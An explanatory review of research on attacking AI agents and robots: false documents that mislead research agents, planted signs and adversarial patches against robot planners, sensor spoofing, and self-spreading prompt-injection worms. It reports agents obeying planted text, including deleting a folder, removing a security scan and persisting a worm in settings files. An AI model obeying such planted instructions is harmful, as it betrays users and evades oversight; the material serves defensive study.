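*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write long reports, using 100 research tasks and 5,933 false documents. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned it. Across six combinations of agent software and language model, no report was misled without the false documents. One false document raised the average share of misled reports to 54.7%. Adding up to four more made little difference, much as the drift rate levelled off in the Potemkin tests.

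The timing of the false documents mattered more than their number. They misled the agent in about 40% to 44% of reports when it saw them before or during its research, and in 85.5% when it saw them just before writing the final version. An agent that sees a falsehood early may still find something that contradicts it. A false document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

Documents in the style of a scientific paper were the most persuasive, at 61.0%, followed by blogs at 53.0%, news articles at 44.0% and social media posts at 37.5%. This seems to contradict the Potemkin finding that a neutral news style works best, but the tasks were different. Scientific papers are a natural source for a research report, while news is a natural source for checking a claim about current affairs. In the business questions of *DRNOISE*, an official audit report was no more persuasive than a trade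 review, but an anonymous forum post was less persuasive. All three studies found that informal, low-status text misleads agents least, though none found it harmless.

Commercial products have the same weakness. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when Zhu and colleagues gave it one false document and in 54% when they gave it three. When the sources had low authority, it endorsed the conclusion in only 8% of reports. The researchers supplied the documents as files because they could not alter what Gemini found online. Users may expect an agent to trust files they have provided.

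### When several sources are really one

*Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes agents that look for independent confirmation and contradictions, which it says "sharply reduces single-source errors". In principle, this works when the sources are independent. If three such sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three copied the same article, the error rate stays at 10%. If an attacker wrote that article, finding more copies of it doesn't help.

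Agents can run many searches and still retrieve many of the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can contribute, like Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same few pages kept coming up for differently worded questions, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a topic.

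The researchers simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the page that an agent retrieves most often for a topic. Depending on the agent, the altered text reached it in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report mentioned the invented product or business in 22% to 37% of all runs. The researchers changed only what the agents received, not the real pages.

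They also found that the filter for surprising text would have removed honest comments before the planted ones, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts. Blocking public forums stopped the attack and lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that the score measures what users lose without first-hand accounts.

Some attackers already seem to be trying this. After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, moderators of medical supplement forums reported posts intended to manipulate AI answers and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and a nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the resulting reports.

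Language models are also poor at discounting repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places and varied the supposed source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences. This training could teach a model to give less weight to copies, but not to recognise when two differently worded articles rely on the same lie.

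The same problem limits automatic fact-checking. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences, a prompt instructing the agent to verify its evidence and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without them, one of the agent systems endorsed the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on its model. With both defences, the rate fell to as little as 15% for one model but was 62% for another, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The checker searched the same pool of documents as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

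Yet five models with web search had all recognised every one of these documents as false when the researchers asked them to check it separately. This suggests that a checker needs access to evidence the attacker hasn't touched. It doesn't show that the models catch every falsehood, because the researchers had kept only documents that all five rejected. For Potemkin's invented papers, a separate copy of the citation index would have been enough, because it wouldn't have listed any of them.

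## Robots: misleading signs and tampered sensors

A robot often has only its own sensors to detect what is on the table or the road ahead, while a fact-checking agent can consult a second index. Anyone who can walk into the room can change what those sensors pick up, and the easiest way is to leave a written sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs against AI models that chose landing sites for drones, drove cars and tracked objects from the air, and against a real robotic vehicle. An attacker can also tamper with the sensor signal, using a printed pattern that means nothing to a person or a radio transmission that imitates a navigation satellite.

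### Planning from a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. To plan a robot's actions, it receives a camera image, the user's command and a system prompt that lists the available actions, such as grab, place, open and close. It writes a plan as a series of these actions, and ordinary control software turns each one into movements. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write this as

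f((p, u), v) → A,

where p is the system prompt, u the user's command, v the image and A the plan. The model processes all three inputs together, so words in the picture can influence the plan just as words on a web page can influence a browsing agent.

Ignoring all text in the scene would keep planted signs from misleading a robot, but it would be unsafe because the robot would miss real warnings too. Suppose a user asks a robot arm to put a toy in a box, unaware that the toy's paint is wet. A handwritten notice beside the toy warns people not to touch it. The robot should heed the notice even though a stranger wrote it and it conflicts with the user's command.

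The robot can arguably act on the notice without breaking the rule that text from the environment has no authority, because the notice only provides information about the paint that the user would want it to act on. But the robot then has to judge whether the notice is true, and a planted sign can be false. A sign can therefore work as a planted instruction, as false evidence or as both.

Chang and colleagues classify signs by what happens if the robot follows them. A sign telling a car to turn right is helpful if it leads around a roadblock, and misleading if it leads off a cliff or was only meant for drivers looking for a car park. An agent fails open if it follows a misleading sign and fails closed if it ignores a helpful one. In security engineering, failing closed usually means refusing access when something goes wrong, which is often the safer choice. Here it means ignoring input from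 the environment, so a car that fails closed drives past a "road closed" sign.

### Helpful and misleading cues

In April 2026, Chang and colleagues tested how well seven models handled helpful and misleading cues, a problem they call trust boundary confusion. They used 100 cases in which a model planned a robot's actions in a room and 250 in which it planned edits to an image. They added a line of text to each image. In the robot cases, a helpful line might warn of wet paint, and a misleading one might tell the robot to drop what it was holding. In the editing cases, the helpful lines were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. The researchers counted a model as following the line if its plan was closer to the line's goal than to the user's.

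Most of the models detected the text more than 80% of the time but often ignored it when planning. The researchers also report that most models were more likely to follow misleading cues than helpful ones, especially in the robot tasks, and that models with better perception were more responsive to both.

Their detailed results for undefended models do not show this asymmetry. The table gives the percentage of cues each model followed, with and without their proposed defence.

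| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

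Without the defence, only Claude followed misleading cues more often than helpful ones. These figures appear to come from the image-editing cases, so the asymmetry may still hold for robots. The clearer problem in the table is that four of the seven models failed closed, following no more than 5% of either kind of cue. They resisted misleading cues only because they ignored nearly all cues, much as Llama-3 avoided Potemkin's traps by hardly using its tools.

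### Separating perception from decision

The defence calls the model three times. The first call only lists the text and symbols in the image. The second compares this list with the user's command and classifies the cue as either a legitimate constraint or an attempt to take over the task. The third writes the plan. If the cue was classified as legitimate, the plan follows it instead of the user's command. Otherwise, the plan follows the command and ignores the cue.

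Across both kinds of task, the defended models followed an average of 2.5% of misleading cues. Chang and colleagues report that most models followed more than 95% of helpful cues. In the table, four models did so, two followed about 90%, and DeepSeek followed only 38%.

Both added steps were necessary. When the researchers added only the first, Gemini followed 36% of misleading cues, up from 5.5%, because it noticed the text but had no good way to judge it. When they added only the second, Gemini followed almost no cues of either kind. A simpler filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced both rates to zero, at least for GPT-4o. That filter would have beaten the three-step defence on the usual measure of attack success.

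The researchers also tried the defence on a real robot arm. An unprotected GPT-4o agent moved a toy rabbit despite a wet-paint notice, but refused a harmless request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". With the defence, the agent raised an alert about the paint and ignored the artwork. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate.

An attacker who knows about the defence could write a sign that looks like a legitimate constraint. The second call lets genuine prohibitions override the user, but a photograph doesn't show who hung a wet-paint notice beside a dry toy. Stopping a defended robot with a false warning should therefore be easier than giving it a new task. A false warning might only be a nuisance in a kitchen, but a car that brakes for a false "road closed" sign on a motorway could cause a crash. Chang and colleagues acknowledge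 that official-sounding signs may be especially effective.

### Four kinds of sign at a sorting table

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) supports that concern. The researchers photographed a table with toy fruit, toy vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on it. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. They wrote 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, and tested each with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command. They ran every combination ten times on each model, for 5,670 trials in total. No robot arm carried out the plans.

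This table shows how often each of the four kinds of hostile note produced the plan the attacker wanted, averaged over the three commands.

| Kind of sign | What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signage | Labelled a place as the usual destination | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task redefinition | Stated a different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
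| Authority impersonation | Claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Conflict | Contradicted the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The harmless greeting never changed the outcome. Plain labels didn't either, probably because the command already named a destination or a rule. False rules worked only when the user's command also stated a rule. More detailed instructions therefore didn't make the robot safer, and Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the added detail gave the attacker a rule to overwrite.

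Notes that claimed authority were by far the most effective. Some said that a basket was out of use or that the robot should avoid it for safety reasons. In a real factory, a robot should often obey such a notice. A model that follows it here is wrong only because the notice is false, and nothing in the photograph shows that.

The researchers also searched the models' explanations for mentions of the note. Nearly all successful attacks (99.9%) involved a plan whose explanation mentioned it. The success rate is therefore roughly the product of two probabilities,

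P(success) ≈ P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note).

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27%, for Gemini 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 29%, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 5%. Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but rejected more of those it mentioned. Qwen mentioned the notes least often and rejected the largest share of those it mentioned. The difference between overlooking a note and rejecting it matters because a model that overlooks misleading signs will probably overlook warnings too.

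Samarakoon and colleagues then tested three mitigations. An instruction to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. A separate call that checked the plan against the original command cut it to 4.1% and 2.9%. Software that found and covered all text in the image cut it to zero for both. All three cut Qwen's rate to zero.

None of them reduced performance on the sorting task, but the task never required reading. Covering all text would be disastrous for a robot that sorts medicines by their labels. The benchmark also had no genuine warnings, so failing closed could not lower a robot's score. The perfect score for covering text is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence that the method is safe in a place with useful signs.

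### Smart glasses and vehicles

The same attack can reach a person through a wearable device. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses in rooms where they had placed printed instructions. They asked 12 models questions that a wearer might ask, such as which way the exit was or whether the path ahead was safe. A visually impaired user might have no way to check the answer.

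Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer in every test of exit directions and stair safety. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a false exit direction, but it gave the attacker's answer about stairs in 61.5% of cases. Distance affected the attack's success more than lighting or viewing angle did. Across all tasks, the success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at two and a half metres.

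Li and colleagues propose software that finds each piece of text, has a language model score how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and blurs only the text with a high score. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, this lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 11.5% for exits and from 100% to 15.3% for stairs. The researchers say the effect on ordinary use was limited, but they don't report how many genuine signs the software blurred.

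*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of misleading signs on a ground vehicle with a camera. The signs succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation tests, depending on the model. The researchers counted any reply containing the attacker's chosen word as a success, so the vehicle would not necessarily have gone the wrong way each time. In a simulated city, they varied the size of the sign. GPT-4o's answers contained the attacker's word in 92% of tests when the object carrying the sign, such as a paper bag, filled 13% of the image. The rate was 84% at 5% of the image and 8% at 3%, where human volunteers also found the text hard to read.

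### Patterns that disrupt movement

An adversarial pattern is an image without words that causes a model to make a large error. To make one, an attacker calculates how small changes to a picture would alter the model's output, adjusts the picture slightly in the most damaging direction and repeats this many times. If the pattern has to work in the real world, the attacker also varies the simulated angle and lighting between adjustments. The result may look like coloured noise or an ordinary picture.

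In the best-known early example, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) used stickers on a stop sign to make an image classifier misclassify it. A classifier only outputs a label, but many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes an image, the robot's current position and a command, and directly outputs the next movements. An error in such a model can therefore immediately cause a wrong movement.

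Attackers don't always need access to the model they want to disrupt. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues used FastWAM, a robot-control model to which they had full access, to search for the pattern that most changed the model's internal data just before it selected a movement. They placed the resulting pattern, a 25-centimetre square, under an object in a simulator and tested it on four other control models without adjusting it. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed with no pattern, with a random pattern and with the better of the researchers' two patterns for that model.

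| Control model | No pattern | Random pattern | Calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

A random pattern also caused some failures, so part of the damage came from putting an unfamiliar object in the scene. But the calculated pattern did much more harm, even to models that were not used to design it. The noise attacks that Chang and colleagues tested on vision-language planners worked far less well on other models. They succeeded in 85% to 94% of cases against the model they were designed for, but in at most 14% against InternVL3 and almost never against GPT-4o.

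The attacker can also choose which object the robot will mishandle. In tasks that involved moving two objects, Liu and colleagues put the pattern under the second. The robots completed only 2% to 3% of these tasks, but in nearly nine out of ten failures they had handled the first object correctly. The pattern did much less harm when it was elsewhere on the table. The researchers also report that printed patterns disrupted a real robot, although they describe that test only briefly.

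In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patterns that look like ordinary pictures but steer a robot towards a chosen action, such as staying still. In one set of tests, they could see only the actions that the target model chose, not its internal workings. The model OpenVLA failed in 79% to 86% of simulated tasks with these patterns, compared with 39.5% with an unaltered picture and 23.5% with nothing added, so the attack accounts for only about half of the failures. The results for a second model, π0-FAST, were clearer. It failed in every task with the calculated pattern, compared with 20.8% with an unaltered picture.

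By default, this method used about 200,000 queries to the target model for each pattern, which would be hard to do unnoticed on someone else's robot but easy on a copy. Once the attacker has the pattern, using it requires only a printer. In one test, a real robot arm putting bread in a basket froze when the researchers put the printed picture in view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back.

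An attacker can also disrupt a robot's task after observing only a short, early part of it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated a fixed pattern from that part of a robot's run. The pattern reduced the robot's success later on, both in simulation and with real robots.

### False positions and distances

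An attacker can also interfere with sensors other than cameras. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. In an attack called spoofing, a nearby transmitter imitates these signals at higher power, and the receiver then calculates a false position.

A lidar sensor fires laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return. A reflection that arrives after time t comes from an object at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A false pulse that reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds after it fires looks like an object 15 metres away. An attacker with a suitable laser could therefore, in principle, make a car brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

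Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe such attacks with what they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Let s be the true state of the world, such as a car's real position. The attacker replaces it with a false observation ν(s), which must belong to a set B(s) of permitted alterations, for instance all positions within ten metres of the real one. The robot's policy π chooses an action a based on ν(s), but the action has its effect in the true state s. The expected total reward from s is

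V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here p is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The false observation appears only in the choice of action. If the receiver reports that the car is in the middle of the road when it is at the edge, steering that would be right for the reported position can send the car into a wall.

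In a small example with three states, the researchers show that the best policy when observations are accurate can be the worst when an attacker alters them. The attacker makes the states look like one another, so every action the policy takes is wrong and it earns no reward. A policy that acts at random does better because it ignores the observations. The researchers also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, since improving the result from one state can make it worse from another.

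They do have one reassuring result. The reward an attacker can take away is at most

α × max TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where ŝ is any permitted false observation of s. TV is the total variation distance from the discussion of forged letters, applied this time to the robot's choice of actions. If small changes in the observation barely change what the robot does, the attacker can't do much harm. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in one step.

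With γ = 0.99, this constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no attack could reduce the robot's total reward by more than 200 times that amount. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the robot's action probabilities by no more than about 1%. In practice, it is mainly useful as a guide for training. Zhang and colleagues penalised policies whose actions changed sharply under small changes in observation, which made the policies considerably more robust in tests on video games and simulated robots. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternated between training the policy and training an attacker, so that the policy faced stronger attacks as it improved.

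A policy that hardly reacts to small changes can also be unsafe, because the robot has to respond to a one-metre difference when one metre separates the road from a ditch.

### A guarantee against small changes

For image classifiers, randomised smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the image will alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a version that works with any classifier. It adds random noise to each of many copies of the image and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

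Suppose the classifier gives its most common answer for a share pA of the noisy copies and its second most common answer for a share pB. The smoothed answer then stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the certified radius,

R = (σ/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)).

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, z(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 in 90% of cases. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

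With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the classifier is more consistent, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius rises to 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers. The attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, in the worst case straight towards the region where the classifier gives the other answer. The share of copies with the original answer then falls from pA to Φ(z(pA) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the first example, a change of size 0.5 reduces this share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. At 0.64, the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

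These are small changes. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by eight levels each. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers could guarantee the correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and that classifier labeled 67% correctly without an attack. At a radius of 1.0, they could guarantee the correct answer for 37%, and accuracy without an attack was 57%.

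A readable sign is far outside this range. Suppose it covers 5% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, roughly the relative size at which GPT-4o still followed most of Ling and colleagues' signs. If it changes each of the three colour values in those pixels by half of the full range, the size of the change is

0.5 × √(0.05 × 224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 43,

or nearly 70 times the radius of 0.64. Even a faint sign that changed each value by a tenth of the range would exceed the radius more than 13 times over. A printed pattern that fills a similar part of the image is out of range for the same reason.

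Noise that a person can hardly see can also be too large for a smoothing guarantee to cover. Chang and colleagues let their noise attack change every pixel value by up to 16 of 255 levels, which can add up to a change of size 24 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They claim a smoothing guarantee for their three-step defence, yet the defended model still followed 34% to 56% of the misleading goals when the attacker had full access to the model. This result is consistent with the guarantee if it covers only much smaller changes. Simply compressing the images worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to between 3% and 8%. However, Han and colleagues report that their printed patterns still worked against common defences that transform the image.

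Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius can't be enlarged without further assumptions about the classifier. Other kinds of noise can protect regions of a different shape, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). But any such guarantee covers only a specified set of changes, and an attacker who can put up a poster isn't limited to those changes. The basic guarantee also applies to the classification of a single image, while a robot chooses a series of movements, each of which affects what it sees next.

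### Authentication and cross-checking

Instruction provenance doesn't help against signal tampering, because a pattern or a false position contains no instruction. Even an image confirmed to come from the robot's own camera can lead to an error. In the bread experiment, the camera worked properly and recorded a real picture in front of it, and the error arose when the control model processed that picture.

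Sensor authentication solves the narrower problem of an attacker on the robot's network posing as the camera. Each sensor marks its readings with a code that only a holder of its secret key can produce, and the robot's computer rejects readings without a valid code. Samarakoon and colleagues point out that the widely used Robot Operating System is vulnerable to programs that join without authentication and send false messages.

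Satellite operators can sign their navigation messages in a similar way, so that attackers can't forge them. Signing does not stop someone from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them slightly later, which also shifts the calculated position. Signing a camera's data also doesn't protect a robot from a misleading picture lying on the table.

Cross-checking compares independent sensors that work in different ways. Suppose a delivery robot has a satellite receiver that is normally accurate to three metres, and also tracks its position by counting the turns of its wheels, with an error of up to 1% of the distance travelled. After 100 metres, the two estimates should agree to within about four metres, so a sudden jump of 50 metres would reveal an attack. An attacker who shifted the satellite position gradually could stay within the four metres, and this margin grows with distance. After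 a kilometre without another reference point, the robot would have to tolerate a difference of 13 metres.

The sensors also need to have different weaknesses. The robots in Liu and colleagues' simulations had one camera overlooking the table and another on the wrist. The pattern appeared in both with the correct perspective, so comparing the two images would have revealed no contradiction. A depth sensor would be more useful, because ink hardly changes a flat sheet's distance from the sensor. It could confirm that an object was on the table, but not whether the object was bread. A car could check the road signs its camera detects against a map, although the map might not include recent roadworks.

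When its sensors disagree, a robot arm at a table can reasonably stop, but a drone in flight needs a way to land safely. A robot that stops at every disagreement is also easy to halt, since an attacker only needs to disturb one sensor.

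## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

A misleading sign affects only the robots that pass it. To do large-scale harm, an attack has to reach many agents, which could happen in two ways. In propagation, a hijacked agent writes an email, file or message that hijacks the next agent to read it. With a common cause, many copies of the same model read the same manipulated page or install the same poisoned tool, without ever contacting one another.

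### An email that copies itself

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated a self-spreading attack called Morris-II, named after a program that spread itself across the internet in 1988. The target was an email assistant the researchers had built, which stored incoming mail and looked up old messages when drafting new ones. The attacker's email contained a passage that combined text designed to make the model obey, an instruction to copy the whole passage into the draft, and a harmful task, such as collecting private details from other emails. The draft then carried the passage to the next recipient, whose assistant stored it too.

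If G is the model and w the attacker's passage, the attack works when

G(a + w + b) = a′ + w + b′,

where the other letters stand for ordinary text. The passage comes out as it went in, so it can pass through any number of assistants.

In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the attack depends on software that automatically stores and retrieves such emails. The experiment showed that such a worm was feasible, but nobody had observed one on public email systems.

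The worm has to copy itself, so Cohen and colleagues looked for it by comparing each draft with the emails the model had read. Their detector caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts. It did worse on a different collection of emails, and they did not test it against an adaptive attacker, who might have the model reword the worm's text.

OpenAI reported more examples in September 2026. Its automated attacker got agents to copy the attacker's text into emails, files and Slack messages, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). One agent also deleted a folder of reports, and another removed a security scan from a build script. These were simulations in which a single agent copied the text, and OpenAI did not demonstrate a chain of infected agents.

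### Experiments with groups of agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack could spread along a chain of agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents that stay active and exchange messages with people and other agents. In each trial, an infected agent tried to get a second agent to add the attacker's text to its own settings file, which OpenClaw loads at every start. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the text on.

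The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Success rates by model ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. These rates aren't comparable with those from the Arena, because the infected agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each. First-attempt success rates ranged from 22% to 62%. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

In chains of up to five agents, the attack spread furthest when infected agents recommended a poisoned skill package, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities. It reached 4.8 agents on average, compared with 4.1 when they shared a link to a web page and 3.0 when they wrote out the instructions themselves. The written instructions gradually became vaguer as models reworded them. A fixed page or package avoids this problem for the attacker, but it also gives defenders one thing to take down.

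In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion. They put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them an ideology and a drive to spread it. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily.

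In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some ideas survived ten hops between agents, but many changed along the way. One message about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. An attacker's message may therefore keep spreading after it has stopped serving its original purpose.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in the system prompt almost stopped the spread, and they call the risk "real but currently limited". They had infected the first agent through its system prompt, so the experiment did not measure how easily an outsider could infect it. Written warnings helped less against AgentWorm, where the most specific warning lowered the success rate from 65% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues found that models read the warning and the planted text in the same file and gave both equal authority.

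Blocking shell commands stopped AgentWorm's harmful tasks but not its spread, so agents could carry the worm without visible signs of infection. Both stopped when the agent's tools ran in a sandbox that discarded changes to the settings file.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different danger, a program that uses a language model to break into computers. The program exploits ordinary security flaws and can spread to a machine that has no agent to hijack.

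### When an outbreak grows

Suppose that each hijacked agent sends the attacker's text to n other agents, and that each of these obeys it and passes it on with probability p. The expected number of new hijackings per hijacked agent is

R = n × p.

The outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. With 50 contacts and the lowest and highest success rates from the Arena, this gives

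50 × 0.005 = 0.25 and 50 × 0.085 = 4.25.

In the first case, an outbreak would reach about 1.3 agents on average, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.25)). In the second, the fifth generation alone would contain about 1,400 agents. With 50 contacts per agent, the threshold is a success rate of 2%. If attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time, crossing the threshold would take more than 200 contacts per agent, which a mailing list could supply.

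The Arena rates are only a rough estimate of p. A worm's p should be lower, because Arena participants wrote their text for a known scenario, whereas a worm reaches inboxes its author has never seen, and the agent must also copy it. But most Arena attacks also had to be concealed from the user, and a worm can sometimes succeed without concealment, which could make its p higher. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, concealed or not, and a p of 2% would put R at about 1.

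The calculation also assumes that every contact has an agent that reads the message and can reply without approval. It counts every contact as new, but colleagues tend to know the same people, so a real outbreak would run out of new agents sooner.

Uneven numbers of contacts have the opposite effect. Suppose nine agents in ten have 10 contacts and the tenth has 410, so the average is still 50. Well-connected agents are more likely to receive messages because they are on more contact lists. If contacts are otherwise random, an agent reached by the worm has 337 further contacts on average, so at a success rate of 0.5%, R is about 1.7 instead of 0.25.

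Time matters too, since an infected agent may keep sending messages until somebody cleans it. Zhang and colleagues modelled an agent that contacts k = 5 others in every round, while people clean a share c of the infected agents per round. Cleaned agents can catch the worm again. The share infected in the long run is

1 + ln(1 − c) / ln(1 + kp),

or zero if this is negative. The table applies their formula to their own success rates and to the two from the Arena.

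| Success rate per contact | 5% cleaned per round | 50% cleaned per round |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (MiniMax M2.5) | 97% infected | 58% infected |
| 40% (Kimi K2.5) | 95% infected | 37% infected |
| 8.5% (highest Arena rate) | 86% infected | Dies out |
| 0.5% (lowest Arena rate) | Dies out | Dies out |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a widespread infection. That follows for the models they tested, but not for models as resistant as the better ones in the Arena. The table is a projection, since no experiment involved a network of thousands of agents.

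### Many copies of one model

A single source can do widespread harm even when R is zero. The journalist's hot-dog hoax fooled several chatbots without any of them passing it to another. Poisoned skill packages can spread from agent to agent through recommendations, and also from a common source when people install them from a public marketplace. AgentWorm's package worked in 82% of trials overall, and in more than half of those with the most resistant model.

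Correlated failure means that agents tend to go wrong together. Suppose a company runs N = 10,000 agents, each of which has a 1% chance of being hijacked on a given day. The expected number is 100. If the failures are independent, the actual number will rarely exceed 130. But if any text that fools one copy fools them all, nothing happens on 99% of days, and on the remaining 1% the company loses control of all 10,000. More generally, if each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of failures is

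Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 10 agents. With ρ = 0.1, it is about 315, although the average is the same. A security test that reports only the average success rate would miss this difference.

Using models from several companies should reduce the correlation but not eliminate it, because the attacks that beat the strongest model in the Arena often worked on the others too.

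### What has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to plant instructions on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation site for a programming library, which contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings, so these were common-cause attacks and did not depend on agents infecting one another.

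Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four made the payment. Two models mistook the fake DeBank site for the real one, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. These results show that the scams could work, but not that anyone lost money.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks. This is evidence that criminals intend to carry out such attacks, but not that they have succeeded. The table sorts the other evidence by who gathered it.

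| Evidence | Gathered by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two scam campaigns on live sites | Zscaler, a security vendor | Attempts |
| 4 of 26 models made the payment | Zscaler | Successes in a test |
| Phishing emails aimed partly at AI assistants | Barracuda, a security vendor | Attempts |
| 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions | Lin, outside the security industry | Attempts |
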